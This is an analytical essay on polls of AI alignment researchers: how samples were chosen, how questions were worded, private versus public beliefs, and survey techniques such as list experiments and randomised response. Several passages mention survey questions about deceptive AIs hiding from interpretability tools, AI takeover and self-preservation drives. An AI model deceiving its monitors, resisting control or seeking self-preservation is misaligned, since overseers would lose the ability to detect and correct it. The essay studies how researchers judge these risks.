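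Tests for deception, scheming and related traits averaged 4.75 for importance, but only four people rated them. Work on validating and applying interpretability methods averaged 4.38, from only eight people. The 53 respondents gave 546 assessments in all, about five per topic, and O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 topics from the ranking because fewer than three people had rated each one.

With so few raters, the top of the ranking is partly due to chance. Three people can happen to agree on an average of 5.00, which 16 people will hardly ever do. Even if all the topics were equally important, those with three or four raters would tend to fill both the top and the bottom of the list. Eight of the 15 highest-ranked topics had no more than four ratings for importance. The high importance rating for detecting hidden abilities in models, an average of 4.38, is more reliable because it comes from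 16 people.

The raters also had a reason to give high scores. People who spend their careers testing models for deception presumably think such tests matter, and the survey encouraged them to rate their own specialty. In their advice to funders, O'Brien and colleagues recommend more money for tests of dangerous abilities and cite "strong expert consensus", which overstates the results. Elsewhere they more fairly ask readers to treat the results as directional.

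### The 2026 summit

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed people who were about to attend. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs this small meeting for leaders in the field of risks to humanity's survival. The published results cover only the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers.

The median respondent saw a 25 percent chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Half of the answers fell between 14 and 50 percent, and the full range was 5 to 95 percent. The median isn't comparable to the 30 percent in Bensinger's survey, because Bensinger set no deadline and asked only about AI. The summit's question didn't mention AI, and one respondent said that part of their estimate came from nuclear war.

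Respondents also had trouble with the term "disempowerment." One put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another wondered how much control most people have over their own lives even today.

The organisers also asked whether people working on these risks should put more or less effort into various problems, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). Support was strongest for work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Forty-three of the 59 respondents (73 percent) wanted more of this work, and the average was +0.78. The average for takeover by misaligned AI was −0.14, which looks like indifference.

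Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 people who expect AGI soon average +0.5 and 29 who expect it later average −0.8. The overall average is (30 × 0.5 − 29 × 0.8) / 59 = −0.14. Readers who saw only the overall average would miss a disagreement that may affect where money and people go.

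An attendee might want less work on a danger and still think the danger is large. For example, they might consider misaligned AI the greatest threat but prefer that the next researcher work on a problem that hardly anyone studies. A commenter also pointed out that the question was ambiguous. Some respondents may have assumed that total effort would grow and asked for more work on everything, while others may have assumed a fixed total, so that more work on one problem meant less on another.

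Only 15 percent of the attendees who responded chose technical safety research as one of up to three fields most in need of significantly more resources. It came tenth out of 14, behind fields such as advocacy, policy and US-China relations. This result is hard to interpret because attendees may have thought alignment was going well, thought technical work already had enough people, or given up on technical work.

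The essays attendees wrote for the event suggest that they disagreed. Some thought alignment could be solvable and that developers had substantially reduced the worrying behavior seen in some recent models. Others thought current models were misaligned in ways that would be disastrous in more capable systems. The published results include no question about this disagreement. The organisers listed "areas of broad consensus", such as the view that the field is short of talent rather than money, but they based these on common themes in the essays, not on a vote.

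### Invited, briefed and polled

One commenter on the published results objected to how the organisers had obtained their respondents' opinions. The organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, then recommended essays by some of the most central figures in that group. Several widely read essays argued for prioritising the risk of AI-enabled human takeover. The organisers then polled the attendees and presented the results as the views of "leaders and key thinkers". The commenter guessed that the attendees' circle accounts for about 30 percent of thinking on AI safety, and thought the survey mostly amplified people who were already prominent.

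One of the organisers accepted part of this criticism, agreeing that an event about risks to human survival selects for people who worry about them, and that some talks and popular essays had stressed AI-enabled takeover. But the organiser said that they soon began ranking the essays by attendees' votes, and that many attendees had probably finished the survey before reading any of the essays, though the organiser admitted to lacking full data on this point. The organiser also thought the results showed a wide range of views.

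The reply is more convincing for some results than others. Few people who have worked on AI risk for years will change their estimate of extinction risk because of an essay they have just read, so the briefing probably had little effect on the median of 25 percent. People have weaker opinions about how to divide additional effort, which is the question the essays addressed. The organisers could settle much of this by comparing answers submitted before the essays circulated with those submitted after.

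Selection is the bigger problem, and changing when the survey is run can't fix it. Another commenter named several schools of thought outside the summit's core circle, including MIRI, academic machine learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. The commenter suggested judging an event's diversity by whether the organisers invited the sharpest critics from each school, which is a good test. An attendee thought about half of the five schools on the commenter's list were decently represented.

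People who expect AGI to be far off are also less likely to make a career of AI safety, and those who worry mainly about present-day harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would have little reason to attend the summit. Attendees' median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and a broader group of safety researchers would probably give a different date.

### Forum readers and a panel of 14

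Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), which studies how to make AI systems compassionate towards all sentient beings, came closest to putting alignment claims themselves to a vote. Its first round, in June 2026, showed how hard such claims are to word. One statement was that robust alignment "requires alignment-relevant intervention during pretraining", the first and longest stage of training. A voter who expected no current approach to work didn't know how to answer. Brazilek and colleagues replied that "disagree" covered both people who thought later training was enough and people who thought the field needed an entirely new method. A count of "disagree" votes would therefore have combined the most optimistic voters with the most pessimistic.

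For the second round, CaML first gave 14 statements to a panel of researchers, who answered privately. (One version of the announcement mentions 15 panelists, but the results name 14.) At the end of July, CaML added one statement, opened the poll to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, and advertised it on LessWrong and a popular blog. Readers cast 1,444 votes in total, an average of about 96 on each of the 15 statements.

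CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* reports that 84 percent of the forum voters agreed with the statement that deceptive AIs "will be able to hide unwanted behaviours from mechanistic interpretability tools". The panel's average was only +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5, and its members' answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.6.

The gap between the voters and the panel may be smaller than it looks, because 84 percent is the share of voters who agreed, while +0.4 is the panel's average strength of agreement. If nine panelists had agreed mildly and five had disagreed, two of them strongly, the panel could have had the same average and spread with 64 percent in agreement. The panel also had only 14 members, so even if CaML had drawn them at random from all alignment researchers, the field's average could plausibly lie anywhere from −1.1 to +1.9.

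CaML asked people to treat their degree of agreement as a probability, and to assume a period of about two years unless a statement said otherwise. On that reading, the panel's +0.4 corresponds to an average probability of 54 percent, and the 84 percent are people who thought the statement more likely true than not. Some people seem not to have answered this way. One voter doubted that current AIs could control their internal activity and guessed that future ones would, without saying when. A panelist said that models would learn to hide only under strong training pressure, and another expected a continuing contest in which neither side wins permanently.

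In the results, CaML summarizes this statement as saying that deceptive AIs "will evade" interpretability tools. That is stronger than saying they will be able to, because an AI that can sometimes evade these tools may still be caught most of the time.

Readers soon questioned who was on the panel. Howie Lempel, commenting on the results, counted about five of the 14 who seemed to work mainly on animal welfare or digital minds, and at least two more with a strong focus on preventing suffering. He doubted anyone would say that nearly half of core alignment researchers work on these topics. CaML agreed and revised its text, which had only listed the panelists, to describe most of them as focused on s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale).

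Concern for animals needn't bias someone's opinion of interpretability tools, but it doesn't make them an expert on the tools. The panel includes philosophers, a well-known blogger and a researcher at Goodfire, a company that develops such tools. The panel's near-neutral average may reflect doubt among specialists, or it may come from people who knew little about the tools. CaML didn't distinguish the two, and says that a middle answer could come from a well-informed respondent with middling confidence or from someone who was unsure.

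The panel's make-up matters a great deal on questions about suffering. The panel leaned towards the view that the next dollar does more good if spent on s-risks than on risks to humanity's survival (+1.2), while forum voters leaned against it (−1.2). The two groups agreed that s-risk research is not on track. Only 3 of 73 forum voters thought it was, and the panel leaned the same way. 89 percent of forum voters wanted compassion to be among the traits that developers instil in AI, but CaML didn't put that question to the panel.

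Some disagreements came from the wording. Votes on the forum were most spread out for the statement that the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering. CaML noticed that people who agreed tended to mean neglect relative to the amount of suffering, while people who disagreed were comparing the field with society at large, which pays the subject even less attention, so both groups could be right.

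Vasco Grilo, a reader who declined to vote, wrote that his answers could range from strongly disagree to strongly agree depending on the definitions. He wanted statements precise enough for a forecasting site. In the discussion under CaML's poll, one of the organisers replied that more precise questions might put people off. That is a real concern for an open poll that depends on volunteers with five minutes to spare, but less of one for a panel of 14, who could reasonably be asked to spend an hour.

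Another 2026 survey, *Studying People to Study AI*, accepted anyone who identified as working on AI safety or ethics, which let in independent researchers and policy specialists who may not publish. It received 93 responses and covered research methods rather than alignment claims, but a survey of alignment claims could recruit the same way to reach people whom a list of authors would miss. The drawback of an open invitation is that the response rate cannot be calculated, since nobody knows how many people saw it.

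### Comparing the answers

The table puts the main results of these polls side by side, along with the closest result from Field's survey.

| Claim or question | Who answered | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI not doing what its deployers intend makes the future drastically less valuable | AI risk researchers, 2021 | 44 | Median 30% |
| A superintelligence with the wrong goals could easily take over | DeepMind alignment team, 2022 | 8 | Broad agreement |
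| The world cannot cooperate to avoid AGI | DeepMind alignment team, 2022 | 8 | Split |
| Current research is on track to solve alignment | Alignment researchers, 2024 | About 125 | General disagreement |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge | Safety researchers, 2025 | 7 | Average 3.71 out of 5 |
| Better tests for deception and related traits would significantly reduce severe harm | Authors and other specialists, 2025 | 4 | Average 4.75 out of 5 |
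| Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | Summit attendees, 2026 | 59 | Median 25% |
| More effort on AI-enabled human takeover | Summit attendees, 2026 | 59 | 73% in favor |
| More effort on takeover by misaligned AI | Summit attendees, 2026 | 59 | Average −0.14 (−2 to +2), split by timelines |
| Deceptive AIs will be able to hide from interpretability tools | Panel, 2026 | 14 | Average +0.4 (−5 to +5) |
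| The same | Forum readers, 2026 | About 96 | 84% agreed |
| S-risk research is on track | Forum readers, 2026 | 73 | 4% agreed |

The most widely supported view across different samples is that advanced AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe. The median answers in 2021 were 20 and 30 percent, nobody in the published summit results put the overall risk below 5 percent, and DeepMind's eight researchers accepted that a misaligned superintelligence could take over. This agreement is less significant than it seems, because people who think the danger is negligible rarely choose to work on it. The few specialists who rated better tests for deception in 2025 also supported them, as did the participants in the Singapore process.

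Alignment researchers may well agree that their work is not on track, but the only evidence for this is a 2024 survey. CaML's result covers a much smaller field, and Transformer's examples suggest that some people have become more hopeful since that survey.

Researchers disagree about the size of the risk, with estimates from people in the same line of work ranging from a few percent to more than 90 percent. They also disagree about whether a deceptive AI could hide from interpretability tools. Answers from CaML's panel varied widely on this question in 2026. In 2022, members of the DeepMind team disagreed about a related question, whether training a model against such a tool teaches it to fool the tool. One member called this an important danger, another thought the training might just as well produce an honest model, and a third wasn't sure it would matter in practice.

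Nobody seems to have asked a reasonable number of alignment researchers whether advanced AI will tend to seek self-preservation. Field's question combined self-preservation with a drive for control and was put to seven alignment researchers, and the DeepMind team judged a narrower argument about one way of reasoning. It would take someone an afternoon to put a clear version of the question to the people AE Studio surveyed.

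Another gap is that none of these polls appears to have covered whether AI systems will become useful for alignment research before they become capable of advanced deception. The DeepMind team identified this question in 2022 as a source of its disagreements, and attendees at the 2026 summit were still arguing about whether handing alignment research to AI is a real plan or only a hope. CaML's statement about interpretability doesn't fill the gap, because it assumes a deceptive AI. A voter who is sure that such a system could hide may think developers have a 1 percent or a 90 percent chance of building one.

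## Private beliefs and beliefs about colleagues

Polls of alignment researchers mostly ask people what they think and take the answers at face value. But people sometimes hide their views, and when many do, their colleagues get a false picture of the field. A person's belief about what colleagues believe is called a second-order belief. Most remarks about "what the field thinks" express second-order beliefs, so the accuracy of these beliefs matters.

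### How a group misjudges itself

In the early 1990s the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked university students how comfortable they were with drinking on campus, and how comfortable they thought other students were. In all four of their studies, students tended to believe that they were more uncomfortable than the average student. This can't be true of students in general, since their discomfort can't on average exceed the average. Students kept their own doubts quiet but assumed that others who drank cheerfully at parties were sincere.

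This is pluralistic ignorance, and it can change people's own attitudes. Over a semester, the men's attitudes moved towards the norm they wrongly believed in, though the women's did not. In *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, Schroeder and Prentice (1998) told some new students about the misperception in a group discussion, while others discussed how to make decisions about drinking. Four to six months later, the students who had learned about the misperception reported drinking less than the others.

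Something similar could happen on a safety team at an AI company. If most members privately doubt the company's plan but nobody says so in meetings, each may take the silence as a sign that the others are confident. A new recruit may then become confident in the plan because colleagues seem to be, even though hardly any of them are.

Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, described the opposite tendency, in which people overestimate how many others would choose as they did. They asked students to walk around campus wearing a large sandwich board. Students who agreed estimated on average that 62 percent of others would agree, while those who refused estimated that 67 percent would refuse.

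Some of this is reasonable, because your own choice is evidence about people like you. Someone who has no other information and considers every possible share equally likely should estimate that 67 percent of people would say yes if she would say yes herself, and 33 percent if she would say no. The students' estimates were about that far apart. But they knew a good deal about their fellow students, so their own choice should have counted for less. In later experiments, people still projected their own answers even when they had other statistics to use.

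A field can show both effects at once. Suppose 70 of 100 researchers doubt a claim. The doubters guess that 40 percent of the field doubts it, and the believers guess 20 percent. Each side gives a higher estimate of support for its own view than the other side gives, as Ross and colleagues would predict. But the average guess is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 20 = 34 percent, less than half the true figure, and most doubters wrongly think they are in the minority.

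To detect pluralistic ignorance, researchers compare the group's average attitude with members' average guess about it. Reed College's *Pluralistic Ignorance* points out that this requires a sample that accurately represents the group. Otherwise, members may guess correctly about the group but appear wrong because the sample's average is different.

### Experts who predicted their colleagues' answers

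In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds language technology. Respondents said whether they agreed with each of about thirty statements, then predicted what share of the field would agree, choosing one of five ranges from 0–20 to 80–100 percent. The survey targeted everyone with at least two papers at the field's main conferences in three years, and 327 of those 6,323 people (about 5 percent) took part.

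| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques can solve any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |
| Most work on explainable models is on the wrong track | 50% | 36% |
| Language models could understand language in some sense | 51% | 49% |

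Respondents misjudged their colleagues' views most on scaling, the idea that more data and computing power are enough. Advocates of scaling were very visible in 2022, and Michael and colleagues suggest that the public discussion did not reflect what most researchers thought. Respondents knew they were divided on AGI, as 58 percent thought it should be an important concern for the field and predictions of that share were similar.

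Some of these gaps may reflect ignorance more than false belief. People with no idea what their colleagues think will probably choose the middle range, which pulls the average prediction towards 50 percent. That alone would make people overestimate a view held by 17 percent and underestimate one held by 88 percent. But it can't explain the errors on explainable models and linguistic theory, where respondents did have false beliefs about their colleagues. Opinion on explainable models was evenly split, but people predicted 36 percent. Half of respondents favored using linguistic theory, but they underestimated that support by at least 12 points.

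Confidence was not a guide to accuracy. The 5 percent of respondents who felt completely confident in their predictions were off by 20.9 points on average, the largest error of any group. Those who felt only slightly confident had the smallest average error, 18.5 points. An insider's confidence about what everyone in the field believes may therefore not be good evidence that the insider is right.

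Nearly three-quarters of the survey's respondents were academics, and 82 percent of academics thought private firms had too much influence, compared with 58 percent of people in industry. Someone who correctly predicted the opinion of the whole field might therefore have appeared to underestimate how common this view was. The survey also closed five months before ChatGPT appeared, so the opinions are old.

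Michael and colleagues took the idea from philosophers. Bourget and Chalmers (2013), in *What Do Philosophers Believe?*, invited 1,972 philosophers at 99 leading departments to answer thirty questions, and 931 did. In a separate metasurvey, 216 of the invited philosophers estimated how their colleagues would answer. They expected an even split on whether statements true by definition are really distinct from statements true because of facts, but 71 percent of those who took a side accepted the distinction. They expected 68 percent to call aesthetic value subjective, but 46 percent did.

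Individual philosophers' estimates were wrong by about 15 points on average, but averaging the estimates can hide these errors. On Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice, the average estimate was within half a point of the truth, while individual estimates missed by about 16 points. So a field may seem well informed about its members' views even though a typical member is not.

The philosophers also underestimated the popularity of their own views, by 2.5 points on average. This may only reflect cautious guessing, rather than the opposite of false consensus. The philosophers generally guessed too low for popular views, and most people hold popular views, so most would guess too low for their own.

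Bourget and Chalmers argue that a field's received wisdom depends on what most members think most members believe. An author who wrongly thinks nearly everyone rejects an idea will defend it at length or leave it out of a paper. When authors leave it out, colleagues see it less often, and the mistaken belief about how many people reject it persists.

### What alignment researchers thought about alignment researchers

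In an AE Studio survey in early 2024, about 125 alignment researchers rated statements of the form "I think X" on a five-point agreement scale, then rated "I think the alignment research community as a whole believes X". AE Studio recruited nearly all of them with a post on LessWrong and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible respondent.

| Topic | What respondents thought | What they expected of the community |
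|---|---|---|
| AGI within five years | Most did not expect it | It generally expects it |
| Capabilities and alignment research | Not mutually exclusive | It sees them as incompatible |
| Significant alignment progress before AGI | Fairly hopeful | It is less hopeful |
| Making the field more multidisciplinary | More than 55% agreed | It is lukewarm |
| Which research directions are promising | Evaluations and interpretability first, theory last | Much the same |

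Respondents thought their colleagues were more pessimistic, and expected AGI sooner, than the survey answers showed. Being hopeful about progress is compatible with the survey's best-known result, that current research is not on track to solve alignment, because a researcher can expect to achieve a lot and still expect it to be too little.

The second question has a flaw that exaggerates some of these gaps. Suppose 55 percent of researchers agree with a statement and everyone knows this. They might all choose "somewhat agree" when asked whether the community believes the statement. A chart would then show 55 percent actual agreement beside 100 percent predicted agreement, although nobody had made a mistake. AE Studio suggests that a future survey let people predict the whole distribution of answers, which would fix this.

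This objection applies less to the results on AGI and on capabilities research, because respondents got the direction of opinion wrong as well as its strength. But the capabilities result has other problems. One of the two statements was that alignment research with some probability of advancing capabilities "should not be done". A researcher could reject this and still think the two kinds of work often conflict. Two respondents also found the wording unclear, according to a footnote in AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*.

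Respondents' accurate prediction of research priorities does not by itself show that they knew their colleagues' views. If every respondent had assumed that colleagues shared their own ranking, the group's predicted ranking would have matched its actual ranking perfectly. Respondents may well have known, because papers and job advertisements show what colleagues work on, whereas nobody has to publish a date for AGI. Telling projection from knowledge would require checking whether respondents with unusual rankings still predicted the usual one. AE Studio has published its anonymised data, so other researchers could attempt this check.

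#### Who took part

A reader who gave up on the survey thought the results needed "a large grain of salt". The reader wrote that the survey was longer than its description implied, so it would mostly attract junior people who valued their time less. The reader also suspected that respondents would not be fully candid with a little-known company. AE Studio replied that the survey took about 15 minutes, that roughly 80 percent of the sample had funding for their work, and that respondents included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR.

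The reply shows that most respondents were real alignment researchers, but not that they were typical. A list of employers with at least one respondent would look the same whether OpenAI supplied one person or thirty. Most respondents were under 30, and a survey that recruits through a public post has no response rate. If senior researchers expected AGI sooner and rarely took part, respondents could have judged the community correctly and still appear to have misjudged it.

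AE Studio's companion survey of effective altruists gives some reason for caution. Respondents considered AI risk less promising to work on than global health or animal welfare, but expected the community to put AI risk first. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, who had results from much larger and broader samples, called this difference overstated. In those samples, AI risk ranked almost level with global poverty and well ahead of animal welfare, and highly engaged members favored long-term causes. Respondents asked about "the community" may have been thinking of its most active members.

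The survey is now more than two and a half years old. Its "next five years" runs to spring 2029, while the same question asked today would cover the period to the end of 2031. The organisers of the 2026 summit asked a different group about AGI dates, and the published results don't include attendees' guesses about one another. No later survey appears to have asked alignment researchers both what they think and what they expect colleagues to think, so there is no current measurement to support claims that the field is gloomier in public than in private, or the reverse.

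### Reasons to answer guardedly

An employee of an AI company who doubts its safety plans may worry about promotion or about losing access to the models she studies. The value of her shares may also depend on what the public thinks of the company. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described both companies trying to convince investors that business was sound while assuring governments that their models were acceptably safe. A published poll in which half the staff called the models uncontrollable would make both tasks harder.

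Researchers outside the companies also have reasons to guard their answers, since most depend on a few funders and hope for good relations with the companies that give them access to models. Concern for reputation can make people either understate or overstate their worry. People in a machine-learning department may consider talk of extinction unserious, while at a gathering of people who work on AI risk, the awkward opinion may be that the danger is small. So pollsters can't correct for guarded answers by assuming that everyone is secretly more worried than they say.

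### Reports of private doubts

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of research on training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers soften their phrasing in the press to sound sensible, but "I hear the same people ...". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed the statement with replies from two senior colleagues. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads work there on supervising advanced models, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

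Hubinger's figure is good evidence of what Hubinger thinks. Coxon's and Marks's statements about other people are second-order beliefs, but they are better founded than a guess in a questionnaire because both men worked with the people they describe. Their statements show that some senior staff talk more fearfully in private than in public. But neither man says how many people he heard this from, and the colleagues most likely to confide in them were probably those who shared their fear. Anna Wang, also of Anthropic, called the worry "a common sentiment amongst my peers" in a reply collected in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), but "common" could mean a third of them or nearly all.

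People who thought Coxon was wrong had less reason to reply, particularly if they worked for the companies he criticised. The replies therefore resemble an open letter, which records only the people who agree with it. Coxon's own views were more measured than some of the headlines. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he did not believe Anthropic was currently cutting corners on safety, but he feared competition would eventually push even a careful company to take greater risks.

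Critics suspect instead that companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals. Drake Thomas of Anthropic answered that he would give up all his shares for a 1 percent better chance of surviving. His answer doesn't settle the question, because an insincere employee would say the same thing. A confidential survey that asked staff the same questions they answer in public would show whether their public statements overstate or understate their fears. No such survey of these companies seems to exist.

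In November, the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that "many employees" of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Mills attributed this to more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

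Two dozen sources are enough for a news story to establish that a serious debate is going on, but very few for a poll. The two companies employ at least roughly 10,000 people, so even if every source was an employee, Mills heard from at most about a quarter of 1 percent of them. Journalists also rightly look for people with something to reveal, so "many" can't be converted into a percentage. The claim is also about releasing particular models, which an employee could oppose solely for fear of misuse.

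Such reports can't show a trend either. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described significant concern among workers at leading AI companies in March 2024, and a co-author of the study it covered called the level of concern difficult to overstate. Staff may be far more worried now, but nobody asked the same group of them the same question at two different times.

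### Anonymity and its limits

Survey designers can make honest answers safer in several ways. To compare them, suppose that 40 percent of 300 alignment researchers at AI companies privately agree with the statement "My employer should stop training more powerful models for now".

The simplest way to measure private beliefs is to ask anonymously. With 300 answers drawn from a large population, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points either way. Anonymity works only if respondents believe in it, and in a small field they have reason to doubt it. If the organisers record employer, gender and years of experience, a woman with ten years' experience at one company may be the only person who fits that description. AE Studio's respondents included only four self-described conservatives, so a colleague might recognise one of them from a single extra detail. Organisers can reduce the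 risk by using broad categories and withholding results for groups smaller than about ten.

Full anonymity also makes it hard to check who is answering. AE Studio used an online form that anyone with the link could open. A better arrangement is for an outside body to send each person on the sampling frame a single-use link and store the answers separately from the names. Respondents then have to trust that body, but only people on the sampling frame can answer, and only once.

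Organisers could measure how much anonymity matters by asking a random half of the respondents to answer under their names. But with 150 people in each half, they could reliably detect only a difference of more than about 11 points. People who refuse to answer under their names would also distort the comparison.

### List experiments

In a list experiment, respondents say how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. Organisers randomly give half the respondents a list of harmless statements, such as "I have taught a university course" or "I learned to program before I was twelve". The other half receive the same list plus a sensitive one. Because assignment is random, the difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share who hold the sensitive view.

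Suppose 150 researchers see four harmless statements and report agreeing with 2.0 of them on average. The other 150 see the same four plus a sensitive one, and report agreeing with 2.4 on average. The estimated share who agree with the sensitive statement is 2.4 − 2.0 = 0.4, or 40 percent. Each researcher reports only how many statements she agrees with, so an answer of "three" reveals almost nothing about her view of the sensitive one.

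The estimate is very noisy because the harmless statements, about things like teaching careers and childhood hobbies, also affect the result. If each harmless statement is true of half the respondents, independently of the others, the counts have a variance of 1.00 for the short list and 1.24 for the long one. The standard error is √(1.00/150 + 1.24/150) = 0.12, and the margin of error is about 24 points. The organisers could say only that between 16 and 64 percent agree. To get the margin down to 5 points, they would need nearly 7,000 respondents, far more than any survey of alignment researchers has reached.

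Organisers can give everyone two lists, adding the sensitive statement to the first list for half the sample and to the second for the other half. Every respondent then contributes to the estimate of the sensitive view, and the margin of error falls to about 17 points. Choosing harmless statements so that people who agree with one tend to disagree with another also helps, because the counts vary less.

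The method assumes that people count honestly and that adding the sensitive statement doesn't change how they treat the rest, but either assumption can fail. A researcher who sees four dull statements followed by one about her employer will notice which one the organisers care about. The method also doesn't protect someone for whom all five statements are true, because a count of five reveals her answer to the sensitive one. She may report four instead, which lowers the estimate.

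### Randomised response

Stanley Warner proposed a more efficient method in 1965. Respondents use a random device, such as a die, and keep the result private, so nobody else can tell whether a particular "yes" is sincere. In one common version, respondents who roll a one must answer "yes", those who roll a six must answer "no", and the rest answer truthfully.

With 300 researchers, about 50 will roll a one, 50 will roll a six and 200 will give their real opinion. If 130 people say "yes", about 50 of them had to. The other 80 are 40 percent of the 200 who answered truthfully. In general, if y is the share who say "yes", the estimate is

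share who agree = (y − 1/6) / (2/3)

The margin of error is about 8 points, not much worse than with a direct question. But the protection is incomplete, because in this example a "yes" raises the probability that the respondent really agrees from 40 to 77 percent. If people told the truth on only two faces of the die instead of four, that probability would rise only to 57 percent, but the margin of error would double.

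| Method, with 300 answers and 40% agreeing | Margin of error | What one answer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Direct anonymous question | ±6 points | The person's view, if anyone can identify her |
| Die, truth on four faces | ±8 points | "Yes" means a 77% chance of agreeing |
| Die, truth on two faces | ±17 points | "Yes" means a 57% chance of agreeing |
| Two lists | ±17 points | Little, unless the count is the highest or lowest possible |
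| One list | ±24 points | Little, unless the count is the highest or lowest possible |

Randomised response fails when people don't answer as the die requires. Someone who disagrees with a statement against her employer may dislike saying "yes" to it, even when the rules require it. If 17 of the 50 people who rolled a one said "no" instead, the organisers would count 113 "yes" answers and estimate about 32 percent rather than 40. Online respondents may also suspect that the website records a virtual roll, so a real die is better.

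Some evidence suggests that these methods make people more honest. Bryn Rosenfeld, Kosuke Imai and Jacob Shapiro tested them by comparing survey answers with the official vote on an anti-abortion measure that Mississippi voters rejected in 2011. People who answered a direct question underreported their votes against the measure. List experiments reduced the error, and randomised response came closest to the real result. Mississippi voters had less to fear from a survey than employees with confidentiality agreements do, but they were also less likely to spot how the methods worked.

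If a field has only 300 members and all of them answer a direct question honestly, there is no sampling error. The die would still leave a margin of error of about 6 points, because the rolls add noise even when everyone takes part. The margins grow quickly for subgroups. For 30 researchers at one company, the four-face version has a margin of about 27 points, so it could not show whether that company differed from the rest.

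### Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec of MIT published a different approach, the "Bayesian truth serum," in *Science* in 2004. It pays people more for honest answers, even when nobody can check them, but offers no privacy. Respondents give their own answer and also predict how everyone else will answer, as in the surveys of philosophers and language researchers. The scoring rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

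For a question with two answers, let x₁ and x₂ be the shares who actually gave each answer. Let g₁ and g₂ be the geometric means of everyone's predictions for those shares. A respondent who gave answer k and predicted the shares p₁ and p₂ scores

ln(xₖ / gₖ) + α [x₁ ln(p₁ / x₁) + x₂ ln(p₂ / x₂)]

The first term, the information score, is positive when the chosen answer is more common than predicted. The second, the prediction score, is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. The organiser chooses the positive weight α, which is 1 in this example.

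Suppose 40 percent agree that their employer should stop training and 60 percent disagree. Those who agree predict that 45 percent will agree, and those who disagree predict 20 percent. The geometric means of these predictions are 0.277 for "agree" and 0.689 for "disagree".

| Answer | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | ln(0.40 / 0.277) = +0.37 | −0.01 | +0.36 |
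| Disagree | ln(0.60 / 0.689) = −0.14 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

People have to answer before they know the result, so this is not simply a bonus for agreeing. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think, which is the reasonable part of the false consensus effect. Someone who agrees expects 45 percent to agree and knows that those who disagree will predict a lower figure, so she expects an information score of about +0.45 for an honest answer and −0.21 for a lie. Someone who disagrees expects only 20 percent to agree, so he expects +0.07 for an honest answer and −0.16 for a lie. Both therefore expect to score higher by telling the truth.

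Prelec's proof assumes that there are many respondents, that they would all make the same predictions if they set their own opinions aside, and that each expects the others to be honest. In a field of a few hundred, some people will know much more than others about what colleagues think. A well-connected researcher might disagree with the statement but correctly predict that 40 percent will agree, and know that most colleagues underestimate that figure. She would score +0.37 by falsely agreeing and −0.14 by telling the truth. Anyone who had read about AE Studio's results could make a similar calculation about AGI timelines. Publishing a field's misperceptions makes them useless for this kind of scoring, though it may help the field in other ways.

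Small numbers cause other problems. With 20 respondents, each answer moves the result by five percentage points, enough to noticeably affect that respondent's own score. Members of a close community could also agree on an answer in advance. And hardly anyone will work through the logarithms, so organisers usually just tell people that honest answers earn the most. The method then relies on trust, which it was supposed to replace.

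Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec tried the scoring rule on more than 2,000 academic psychologists in a 2012 study of questionable research practices. They told one group that a donation to charity would depend on how truthful the rule judged their answers to be. In that group 1.7 percent admitted to having falsified data, compared with 0.6 percent of the others. The incentive seems to have made a few people more candid, since almost nobody has a reason to confess falsely to this. Opinions about an employer's safety plans are harder to interpret, because a higher figure could mean more honesty or more people guessing which answer would score well. A donation to charity is also a weak incentive for an employee who thinks she could lose her job for answering honestly.

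## Interviews and structured debate

Two researchers can tick the same box in a poll and mean different things. Many voters in CaML's June 2026 polls explained in the comments how they had read the statements, and these explanations show how often this happens.

### One statement, several readings

One statement was that AI alignment to humans "will in practice avoid moral catastrophes to animals". Pablo Ariño Fernández took alignment to mean that an AI serves the goals of its users and creators. He saw ending factory farming as a separate matter and disagreed completely with the statement. Max Clarke thought alignment requires an understanding of good and bad, which an aligned system would clearly apply to animals too. The two may expect similar AI systems and differ mainly about which ones to call "aligned".

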